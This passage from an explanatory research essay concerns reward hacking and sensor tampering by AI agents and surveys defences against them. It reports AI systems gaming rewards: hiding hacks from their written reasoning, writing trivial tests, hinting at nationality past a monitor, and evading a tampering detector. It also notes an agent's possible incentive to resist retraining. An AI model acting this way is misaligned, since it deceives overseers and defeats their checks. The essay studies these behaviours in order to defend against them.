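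The term −xz means that changing both together takes less effort than changing each separately, perhaps because someone who has studied finds contributions easier to write. An applicant who maximises z minus this effort raises study by 0.5 and contributions by 1.25, and skill rises by 0.5. If study and contributions instead compete for the same evenings, the term becomes +xz. The company sees the same 1.25 rise in contributions, but the applicant cuts study by 0.5 and skill falls by 0.5.

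An evaluator can get the missing causal knowledge from the gaming itself. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the decision-maker does not know which features affect the outcome and uses people's responses to its rules to find out. The company could reward contributions for a while and then measure the skill of the people it hired. Engineers could reward a packing robot for rattling boxes and then look inside them. The evaluator must be able to observe the target directly, at least occasionally. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reviews such methods and notes that they also require assumptions about the causal structure. Some of the methods it describes learn from repeated trials, and others use changes in the published rule as natural experiments, but they work only for predicting quantities, not for sorting cases into classes.

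### When a score can still draw out real work

In the effort example, the agent always gains more by putting effort into appearance. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out exactly when an evaluator can avoid this. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among various actions. The evaluator sees only certain features, such as exam marks, and each feature rises with effort on some of the actions. The scoring rule must be *monotone*, which means that raising a feature never lowers the score and that the agent can always raise its score by raising some feature.

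Whether the agent makes the effort the evaluator wants depends on how little other effort could replace it. Let κ be the smallest amount of effort, spent in any way, that keeps every feature at least as high as one unit of the desired effort would. If κ is less than 1, no monotone rule will make the agent put effort into the desired action, because the agent could replace that effort with a smaller amount and use the remainder to raise its score further. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will make the agent spend its whole effort budget on the desired action. The size of the budget and how fast returns diminish affect which weights are best, but not whether such weights exist.

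For the proxy t + 2m, half a unit of appearance replaces a unit of real work, so κ is 0.5 and no monotone rule gets the agent to do any real work. More elaborate rules also fail. If the evaluator gives the top score for a proxy of exactly 1, the value that honest work produces, the agent can reach 1 with half a unit of appearance and then stop. If the evaluator instead infers that t = 2 − P and rewards low values of the proxy, the agent scores best by doing nothing.

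Scoring an agent on two proxies can lead it to work on the target when either proxy alone would not. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying is not the quickest way to raise either mark, but matching the gains from an hour of study takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of either trick adds 1.5. But if the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, an hour of cheating adds more to the grade than an hour of study, and the same is true of homework and copying.

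By the same reasoning, using a camera and a scale together can get the robot to pack honestly, even if the quickest way to raise the camera's reading is to show it a photograph and the quickest way to raise the scale's is to add a brick. This fails if one decoy raises both readings fast enough. Suppose a minute of packing adds 2 to each reading and a minute of wrapping bricks in foil adds 2.5 to each. Then 48 seconds of wrapping raises both readings as much as a minute of packing, so κ is at most 0.8, and the robot stops packing however the engineers weight the two readings.

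Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how every kind of effort affects every feature. Miller and colleagues show that this causal knowledge is necessary, and getting it is the hard part when the agent is a robot. Engineers who have never thought of foil-wrapped bricks will calculate κ without them and wrongly conclude that their weights are safe.

### An estimator that expects gaming

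An estimator with an accurate model of how agents game its readings could correct for the gaming. Employers do this in the career model of Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*. They cannot see a manager's ability, so they infer it from results and set later pay accordingly. The manager therefore works harder to look more able. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, so on average they judge ability correctly. The manager still has to make the effort because, without it, employers would still subtract the expected effort and underestimate the manager's ability. Economists call this *signal jamming*. In Holmström's model the extra effort is productive, though managers may exert too much of it early in their careers. Effort that only improves appearances is entirely wasted.

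The lamp beside the thermometer gives a simple version. Suppose rooms average 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and a controller cannot change the temperature of its own room. Its score is the estimator's best guess of that temperature, minus its costs. The thermometer's error also has a standard deviation of 2, so the estimator splits the difference between the reading and 18. The controller can use the lamp to raise the reading by m degrees, at a cost of m²/8. Its net gain is

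$$\frac{m}{2} - \frac{m^2}{8},$$

which is largest at m = 2. The controller pays 0.5 and raises the estimate by 1 degree.

Suppose the estimator now learns about the lamp and subtracts 2 from every reading, so its estimates are again right on average. Each extra degree from the lamp still adds half a degree to the estimate, so the controller's best choice is still m = 2, and its score averages 17.5. If it switched the lamp off, the estimator would still subtract 2 and the score would average 17. The controller therefore keeps the lamp on even though the estimates are no longer biased.

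To subtract the right amount, the estimator must account for how far the lamp moves the reading, what the lamp costs to run, and how much weight the controller gives the score. An estimator trained before the lamp was added subtracts nothing. Retraining would correct this only if the labels came from another source, such as a second thermometer.

The estimator also needs information about which controllers have lamps. Suppose half the rooms have a lamp that adds 4 degrees to the reading. Without that information, the best fixed correction is to subtract 2 degrees from every reading. The lamps also make the readings less reliable, so the estimator should now move its estimate by only a third of the remaining difference. Its estimates are then, on average, two thirds of a degree too high in rooms with lamps and two thirds too low in the others. They are still right on average over all rooms,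 but designers who keep the highest-scoring controllers will mostly keep the ones with lamps, and a room that really is warmer raises the estimate by less than before.

The lamp leaves the camera's reading partly dependent on the room, but a photograph that matches the camera's normal error rate replaces the reading altogether. If a robot puts up such a photograph on every run, a fully informed estimator correctly gives the box no chance of being full. A robot that then packed a real part would produce the same positive reports and still score zero. An accurate estimator can therefore leave the agent with no reason to do the task.

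### Gaming as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems and argues that reward hacking is a structural result of finite evaluation, whatever training method developers use. Its main theorem rests on four axioms: task quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity; the evaluation covers only some of them; the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation; and the agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.

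They describe the agent as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designers' own aims, drives its behaviour. If w is a dimension's true importance and r is the weight that the evaluation gives it, the agent acts on the weights

$$\tilde w = \begin{cases}\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,w & \text{if the evaluation covers the dimension}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

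The theorem is that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designers would want, and puts in strictly less whenever every dimension gets some effort. For example, if two dimensions are equally important and the quality of each is the square root of the effort it gets, the best split of one unit of effort is half and half. If the evaluation covers only the first, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it puts 0.8 of its effort into the first and 0.2 into the second. Total quality falls from 1.41 to 1.34.

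The ratio r of the agent's weight on a dimension to the true weight also predicts which dimensions will get too much effort. Wang and Huang propose calculating r directly for reward models whose internals engineers can inspect, to predict the distortions before release. If a model learned from raters who prefer pleasing answers to accurate ones, r will be higher for pleasing people than for accuracy, which predicts flattery.

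A second result, about agents that use many tools, needs a fifth axiom, that a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools interact in ways that affect quality. The number of dimensions then grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools give at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 1,090. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover at most 53% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 9% for 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless the resources for evaluation also grow with the square of the number of tools. However, this count treats all dimensions alike, and most interactions between tools may matter very little. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation omits.

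The theorem requires that some qualities get no weight in the evaluation, which is more than its second axiom states. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it compresses every quality into one number, but one number can still depend on every quality. If the score in the two-dimensional example were the sum of both qualities, the agent would split its effort evenly, as the designers want. An estimator's belief that the target holds is also one number, and maximising it is harmless when the belief is correct.

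The theorem also doesn't address photographs. Its model assumes that the evaluation measures the covered dimensions correctly and that the agent can raise them only by doing real work on them. The theorem proves that the agent will neglect the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover. Wang and Huang treat interference with the evaluation separately. They conjecture that an agent below some level of capability puts all its effort into production, and that above this level it starts making its output harder to evaluate, because further production brings diminishing returns. Making the agent more capable could then leave the designers worse off for a time. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument for this threshold is incomplete. Greater skill could shift the packing robot toward either more real packing or more interference with the evaluation.

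### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. The written reasoning is then a proxy for what the model does. The model can stop mentioning shortcuts by no longer taking them, but it can also keep taking them and leave them out of its reasoning.

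To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

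The 61% greatly overstates the change in behaviour. If we take the 26% as the growth in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (89 mentioned, 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (about 80 mentioned, 46 silent). On this rough calculation, mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth, while silent ones quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

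In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that this pressure caused the rise in hacking, which ordinary training for a high score could have produced alone. Unlike placing a photograph over a lens, the model's change was to its own output and not to what a sensor saw. But the written reasoning failed as a proxy in the same way as the camera's reports, because it could look cleaner without the behaviour improving.

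## Which defences work, and where does each fail?

In the small training run that Google analysed for its Gemini 4 Argon report, pressure on the written reasoning made the model mention hacking less often but did not reduce the hacking. Any penalty on the visible signs of cheating carries this risk. Most proposed defences instead change what the score depends on, make cheating harder, or reduce what the agent gains from it.

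### Scoring the whole history

An estimator that scores the complete record of readings and commands can detect that the robot fetched a photograph a minute earlier, which an estimator that judges only the latest image cannot. Everitt and colleagues show that such a record is enough in principle if some deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history, reliably does the task (Claim 7). A reward function with access to the whole history can then check whether the agent has followed that policy so far, and give reward only if it has. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it would reward an agent that steps up once, then goes right, then stops. Collecting fakes takes different moves, so it earns no reward.

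This is hardly practical, since designers who could write down the right policy would simply install it. They want a reward function that detects when a task is finished and leaves the agent free to find an efficient way to finish it. Such a function has to score histories that nobody foresaw, and the agent can look for ones that the function scores wrongly.

### Scoring the agent's own belief

An agent that plans with a model of the world often has better information about its own tricks than the estimator does. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed basing the score on that information. His agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a prior ρ that favours simpler models:

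$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

It then computes its utility from the hidden states of that model. If all that matters is a yes-or-no variable s, such as whether the box contains a part, the utility is

$$u(h) = P(s \mid h)\,u(h, s) + P(\text{not } s \mid h)\,u(h, \text{not } s).$$

If a full box has a utility of 1 and an empty one 0, the expected utility is the probability that the box is full, which is also the score an estimator would give. But here that probability comes from the model the agent uses for planning, which predicts that the box behind the photograph will be empty. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes the viewer's ideas about a make-believe world but not about the real one.

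Designers have to define the target before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, pictures or other specifications, which it later matches to structures in the model. These specifications may match nothing, or may match the wrong structure, such as "whatever looks like a part". He supports the proposal with two small examples and acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

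Everitt and colleagues work out when belief-based scoring removes the incentive to tamper with the sensors. One condition is that the scorer reads the belief correctly. Suppose the model stores its belief as two numbers, the probability that a box is full and then the probability that it is empty, and after retraining it stores them in the opposite order. A 90% belief that a box is full changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). A scorer that still reads the first number rewards the robot for leaving boxes empty.

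An agent that takes changes to its model into account when it plans may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model (Claim 8), and might therefore resist useful retraining. An agent that plans as if its present model would determine all its future actions has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The relation between the world and the agent's belief is then stable, so a scorer could in principle learn to read the agent's beliefs. But if the scorer misreads some beliefs, the agent has reason to get into those belief states to fool the scorer.

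The other condition is that observations sometimes reveal the truth. Training a model to predict readings favours keeping track of the part only if some later reading could depend on it. In the grid, the agent can clear the fakes from its view, so a model that lost track of the real diamond would predict the cleared view badly. But if someone glued a photograph over a robot's only camera, every later image would be the same whether the box was full or empty, and training would not favour representing the part at all. Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the agent only when its history makes success clear, which gives it an incentive to produce revealing readings.

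Belief-based scoring doesn't correct the agent's own mistakes, such as those a robot makes because it doesn't know about the patch of oil. So far, only causal diagrams and toy examples support this defence, and Everitt and colleagues leave experimental tests to later work.

### Making tampering harder than the task

More sensors help if they make faking success harder than achieving it. Suppose three cameras watch the box from different sides, and one badly placed photograph exposes the trick. A robot that places each photograph well 95% of the time, independently of the others, fools all three cameras 86% of the time. If it can pack a part successfully 95% of the time, it has more reason to pack than to cheat. The defence fails if practice raises its success with each photograph to 99%, because it then fools all three cameras 97% of the time, more often than it packs successfully.

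Paul Christiano argues for this approach in the Alignment Research Center essay that compares tampering to Carmichael numbers. Engineers could install many redundant sensors and study how an attacker might compromise them, with AI systems helping to design the sensors and find their weaknesses. The sensors would only need to give a judge enough evidence to decide whether a particular record of actions and readings might involve tampering, not to prove that it did. The judge could be very strict and reject anything "avoidably funny". If a packing robot never needs to pass its arm in front of the lens, the judge can reject every run in which it does. In many of the more alarming plans, the agent builds a second agent to do the tampering, and supervisors can look for that too.

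Christiano has two worries about relying on this. The first is that a predictive model trained on files in a data centre may be predicting whatever number ends up in the file, rather than what the sensor recorded. It would then rate actions that led to someone overwriting the files as successful, and better cameras would not help.

His second worry is that the most capable AI systems would still have reason to tamper, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could end that advantage. He describes this as a vague unease that careful thinking about the actual risks might resolve. The three-camera example supports this worry, since the robot cheated as soon as its skill with photographs improved.

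Adding sensors also has diminishing returns if one action can corrupt several of them, because an estimator can correct for the corruption only if fewer than half of the sensors that show the difference are corrupted.

### Leaving a sensor out of the score

Engineers can also hold out a sensor, keeping its readings out of the score and using them only as a check. Suppose the score depends on a camera, and a scale under the box is held out. If the robot shows the camera a photograph of a full box, the scale still registers an empty one, and engineers can detect the trick from the mismatch. Fooling the scale wouldn't raise the robot's score, so the robot has no reason to try.

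Holding out a sensor works only if the trick that fools the scored sensors doesn't also fool the held-out one. A photograph taped to one lens doesn't affect a second camera, but a fake part in the box fools both. Adding scored cameras can make this problem worse. A photograph is the easiest trick against one camera, but against twenty, a fake part may take less work than twenty photographs, and it would also fool a held-out twenty-first camera. A held-out sensor therefore gives more protection if it measures something different from the scored ones.

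Readings taken before the robot acted can provide a similar check. If the camera recorded a scratch on the part before the robot picked it up, a photograph of another part won't show that scratch. The check fails if the robot photographs the same part first.

A held-out sensor also becomes less informative each time engineers act on what it shows. Suppose their method of building robots is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method produces an honest robot 80% of the time, one that fools only the scored sensors 15% of the time, and one that fools every sensor 5% of the time. For a bad method, the figures are 5%, 80% and 15%. If the first robot passes the held-out check, it is honest with probability 0.81. If three robots fail and a fourth, built by the same method, passes, the probability is only 0.27, because the failures are evidence that the method is bad. Adjusting one robot until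 the mismatch disappears is even riskier, because the held-out sensor then shapes the robot much as the score does.

### Testing a sensor with random settings

Inspectors in nuclear arms control have a similar problem, because the country they are inspecting may tamper with their radiation detectors. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) tests an active check, which involves changing a detector's settings at random and comparing its responses with those of a trusted reference detector given the same settings.

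The experiment used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers. Each recorded sequences of 100 gamma-ray spectra, which are counts of gamma rays at each energy. For each spectrum, the program randomly chose a pulse width, a gain, and a system clock time within the past week. The simulated attack was hidden code that ran only on Sundays and recorded each gamma ray a second time with probability 0.5. A country could use such code to hide the removal of radioactive material by keeping the recorded count from falling.

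An inspector who ran every test on a Tuesday, without changing the clock, would never have triggered the Sunday attack. If the test dates were random, ten tests would all miss Sunday about 21% of the time, and a hundred would almost never all miss it.

To compare two spectra x and y with J energy bins, the researchers used

$$\chi^2/\nu = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(x_j-y_j)^2}{x_j+y_j}.$$

A bin with 100 counts in one spectrum and 110 in the other contributes about 0.5 to the sum. If the attack raises a count of 100 to 150, the bin contributes 10.

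When a detector served as its own reference, a fixed threshold separated the attacked measurements from the clean ones. Comparing one detector with another was harder, because normal differences between them gave values of roughly 3 to 15 without any attack. But when the researchers plotted the values against pulse width, the clean measurements formed a curve and the attacked ones lay clearly above it. They judged this by eye and reported no false-alarm rate. The first measurement after start-up was sometimes about as high as an attacked one, which could cause false alarms.

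The method depends on a reference that nobody has tampered with and on tests that the attacker cannot recognise as tests. It also checks only the detector, so it would miss a decoy source. An intact detector would respond to the decoy normally at every setting.

For the packing robot, an inspector could hold up a test card at random times and compare the camera's image with that of a trusted camera. This would expose a photograph taped over the lens, unless the robot noticed the inspector and took the photograph down first. The test would not expose foil in the box. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for linear systems, a sufficiently capable attacker can produce false readings that respond to every disturbance just as real ones would.

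### Penalising uncertainty

Errors in the learned dynamics call for a different defence. Wang and colleagues list a method called MOPO as a representative defence at this stage. Methods of this kind are *pessimistic*, which means that they subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. If p̂(a) is the predicted chance that action a succeeds and u(a) measures the uncertainty, the agent maximises

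$$\hat p(a) - \lambda\,u(a),$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data.

In the earlier example of 1,000 manoeuvres, the estimator rated one bad manoeuvre at 0.99 and all the others at 0.8. Suppose the models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01 for ordinary manoeuvres and 0.30 for the bad one, which hardly appears in the data. With λ = 1, an ordinary manoeuvre scores 0.79 and the bad one 0.69, so the robot avoids it. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.795 and 0.84, so the robot still picks the bad one.

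If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, the method comes with a guarantee. Let p be the true chance of success. If the agent chooses a, then for any alternative b,

$$p(a) \;\geq\; \hat p(a) - \lambda u(a) \;\geq\; \hat p(b) - \lambda u(b) \;\geq\; p(b) - 2\lambda u(b).$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest penalised score. The agent therefore does almost as well as it would have with any action whose outcome the model predicts confidently.

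Raising λ to be safe can make the robot pass over its best option. A new manoeuvre with a true and predicted success rate of 0.95 but a spread of 0.20 scores only 0.75 when λ = 1. The guarantee also fails when models agree on a wrong answer. In the humanoid experiment of Amigo and colleagues, the spread among the smaller model's predictions was 0.275 times its error, so a penalty based on that spread would have needed a λ of about 3.6 just to match the average error.

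An uncertainty penalty does little against a convincing fake. A photograph of a full box gives the estimator the kind of reading it has received most often. Five estimators all trained on images from uncovered lenses will each score the photograph near 0.997, with almost no spread. The penalty may even be larger for real packing, which sometimes produces an odd camera angle or a shadow on which the estimators disagree, while a good photograph looks the same every time.

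The penalty can still help if the estimator also receives the robot's commands and its training data contains no trips to the shelf with the photographs. The penalty helps less as such trips enter the data.

A related safeguard limits how far the trained agent can move from its starting behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The right limit is also hard to choose when the overseer can't tell that the agent is cheating. And the limit does little against errors already present in the starting behaviour, such as opening the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

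### Rating an action the agent did not take

The defences above try to make the score more accurate. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) instead assumes that the agent can corrupt its feedback, and proposes a way to keep training from rewarding it for doing so.

In this method, a supervisor rates how much they approve of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the *query*. Training adjusts only the probability of the query.

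Suppose the robot packs half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor scores packing 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, packing earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the robot learns to tamper. With a separate query, the extra 10 arrives half the time, whichever action the query is about. Packing then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, so the robot learns to pack.

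In general, let δ(k) be the supervisor's true approval of query k, and c the amount that the executed action adds to the feedback. The average training step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The symbol ∇ log π(k) stands for the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The two terms separate because c and k are independent. The last factor is zero because making some actions more likely must make others less likely, so the corruption cancels out on average.

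The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback for every query. The method can fail when an action raises the feedback only for queries about itself, which Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action. If tampering adds 10 only to the feedback on queries about tampering, packing averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so the robot learns to tamper. The method also needs supervisors who can accurately judge actions they never see carried out.

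The team tested the method in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback in movable blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored and written feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
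| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and 18% with policy gradients, two standard ways of training an agent. Decoupling cut it further, to 12% and 6% respectively. The 6% equals the rate for an agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks, so it probably reflects accidental contact.

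The experiments gave the method one advantage, because the approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was more reliable than a human supervisor or an estimator would usually be. The tampering also changed stored feedback directly. The argument still applies to a photograph that raises every rating equally, but not to a decoy that makes its own construction look like good work.

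### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues use a similar idea in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses each action to maximise only

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so the foresight has to come from the overseer.

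The agent can still do more than copy an expert. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert would earn after the agent's action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. An agent that does this at every step earns, on average, at least as much reward as the expert would.

In Camera Dropbox, MONA kept agents from blocking the camera. To check whether this was only because the agents had never tried blocking it, the team started with an agent that always did, and MONA training taught it to push in a single box instead. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, blocking the view took one, two or three boxes, and the more it took, the further ahead the agent could plan without learning to do it. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest trick takes.

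Two other experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose input was already sorted, and then code that returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, reliable tests. The model trained with MONA, given the same feedback, had a lower measured reward but did better on the reliable tests.

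In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model received 1 if its decision matched the rewarded one and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

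A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still scored above 0.4, because it had learned to hint at nationality through how favourably it described the applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance. The monitor seems to have mattered little, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid them.

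How designers produce the approval is critical. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the hidden signals came back, because the trained model learned to influence the fixed one. They recommend having the overseer predict how useful an action will be, without observing what it leads to. Even a prediction market could fail, because traders who noticed the hidden signal might correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve of the signal without understanding it.

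MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If designers treat a whole packing attempt as one step, the agent can hang up the photograph and be scored for it within that step. Designers could also bring back the incentive to plan ahead if they keep only the trained agents with the highest total scores, much as population-based training did for Krueger and colleagues' learners.

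The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which puzzled expert Go players at first but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and proposed it for much more capable ones.

### Relying on the agent to know

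If an agent can tamper only on purpose, its computation may differ between tampering and ordinary work. The Alignment Research Center essay considers a plan based on this. Engineers would first harden the sensors until no agent could fool them by accident. They would then look for the difference in the part of the system that proposes actions, even if it is absent from the part that predicts the results of those actions.

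Suppose random plans do the task once in a thousand tries and fool the sensors once in a million. About one in a thousand of the plans that look successful is then a fake. If a more competent proposer raises both rates 500-fold, that share stays the same. But if it does the task half the time and fools the sensors a tenth of the time, one in six apparent successes is a fake. Its success rate at tampering has then risen 100,000-fold, compared with 500-fold for the task. Christiano hopes that such a proposer must process tampering plans in a recognisably different way.

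He considers this the harder half of the plan, because a proposer might produce plans that work without distinguishing why they work. The figures also depend on the agent picking at random among plans that look successful. If it searches for the highest score instead, it can pick a fake even when fakes are very rare.

Another option is to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, build a detector for those cases, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply. Engineers might, for example, monitor how hard it is to get the AI to answer questions about its surroundings. Detectors that read a model's internals are a step towards this, but their results vary greatly between tasks.

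Using such a detector as a training signal is risky, as Uesato and colleagues found with one that judged behaviour. They trained a network to recognise tampering and tested it on an agent that had never trained against it. The network detected every episode with tampering. They then penalised a new agent based on the network's output and ended the episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering passed 0.5. The new agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without ending the episode. It had learned to move between the two blocks and shift each one slightly at a time, instead of carrying one block away as earlier agents had.

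The same detector did help an agent that received its true rewards outside the simulated world. Tampering fell from 6% to 2%, with little loss in task performance. The penalty only had to discourage accidental tampering, because this agent had nothing to gain by evading it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with training that removes the incentive to tamper. Engineers can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the agent.

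Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

### Matching the defences to the routes

An agent that can't use one route may switch to another, so designers need to consider the defences together.

| Route to a false belief | Defences that can help | What can still get through |
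|---|---|---|
| Changing what a reading means | Belief-based scoring, held-out sensors, active checks, decoupled approval | A trick that also fools the held-out sensor, or that the agent suspends during tests |
| Building a decoy | Sensors of a different kind, belief-based scoring | A decoy that matches on every sensor, or that the scorer's definition of the target includes |
| Going where the learned dynamics are wrong | Uncertainty penalties, more frequent readings | Errors on which all the models agree |
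| Keeping a revealing reading away | Scoring the whole history, held-out sensors, MONA | Blocking that looks accidental, or that pays off within a single step |
| Shaping what the estimator learns | MONA, labels from direct inspection | Selecting finished agents by their total score |
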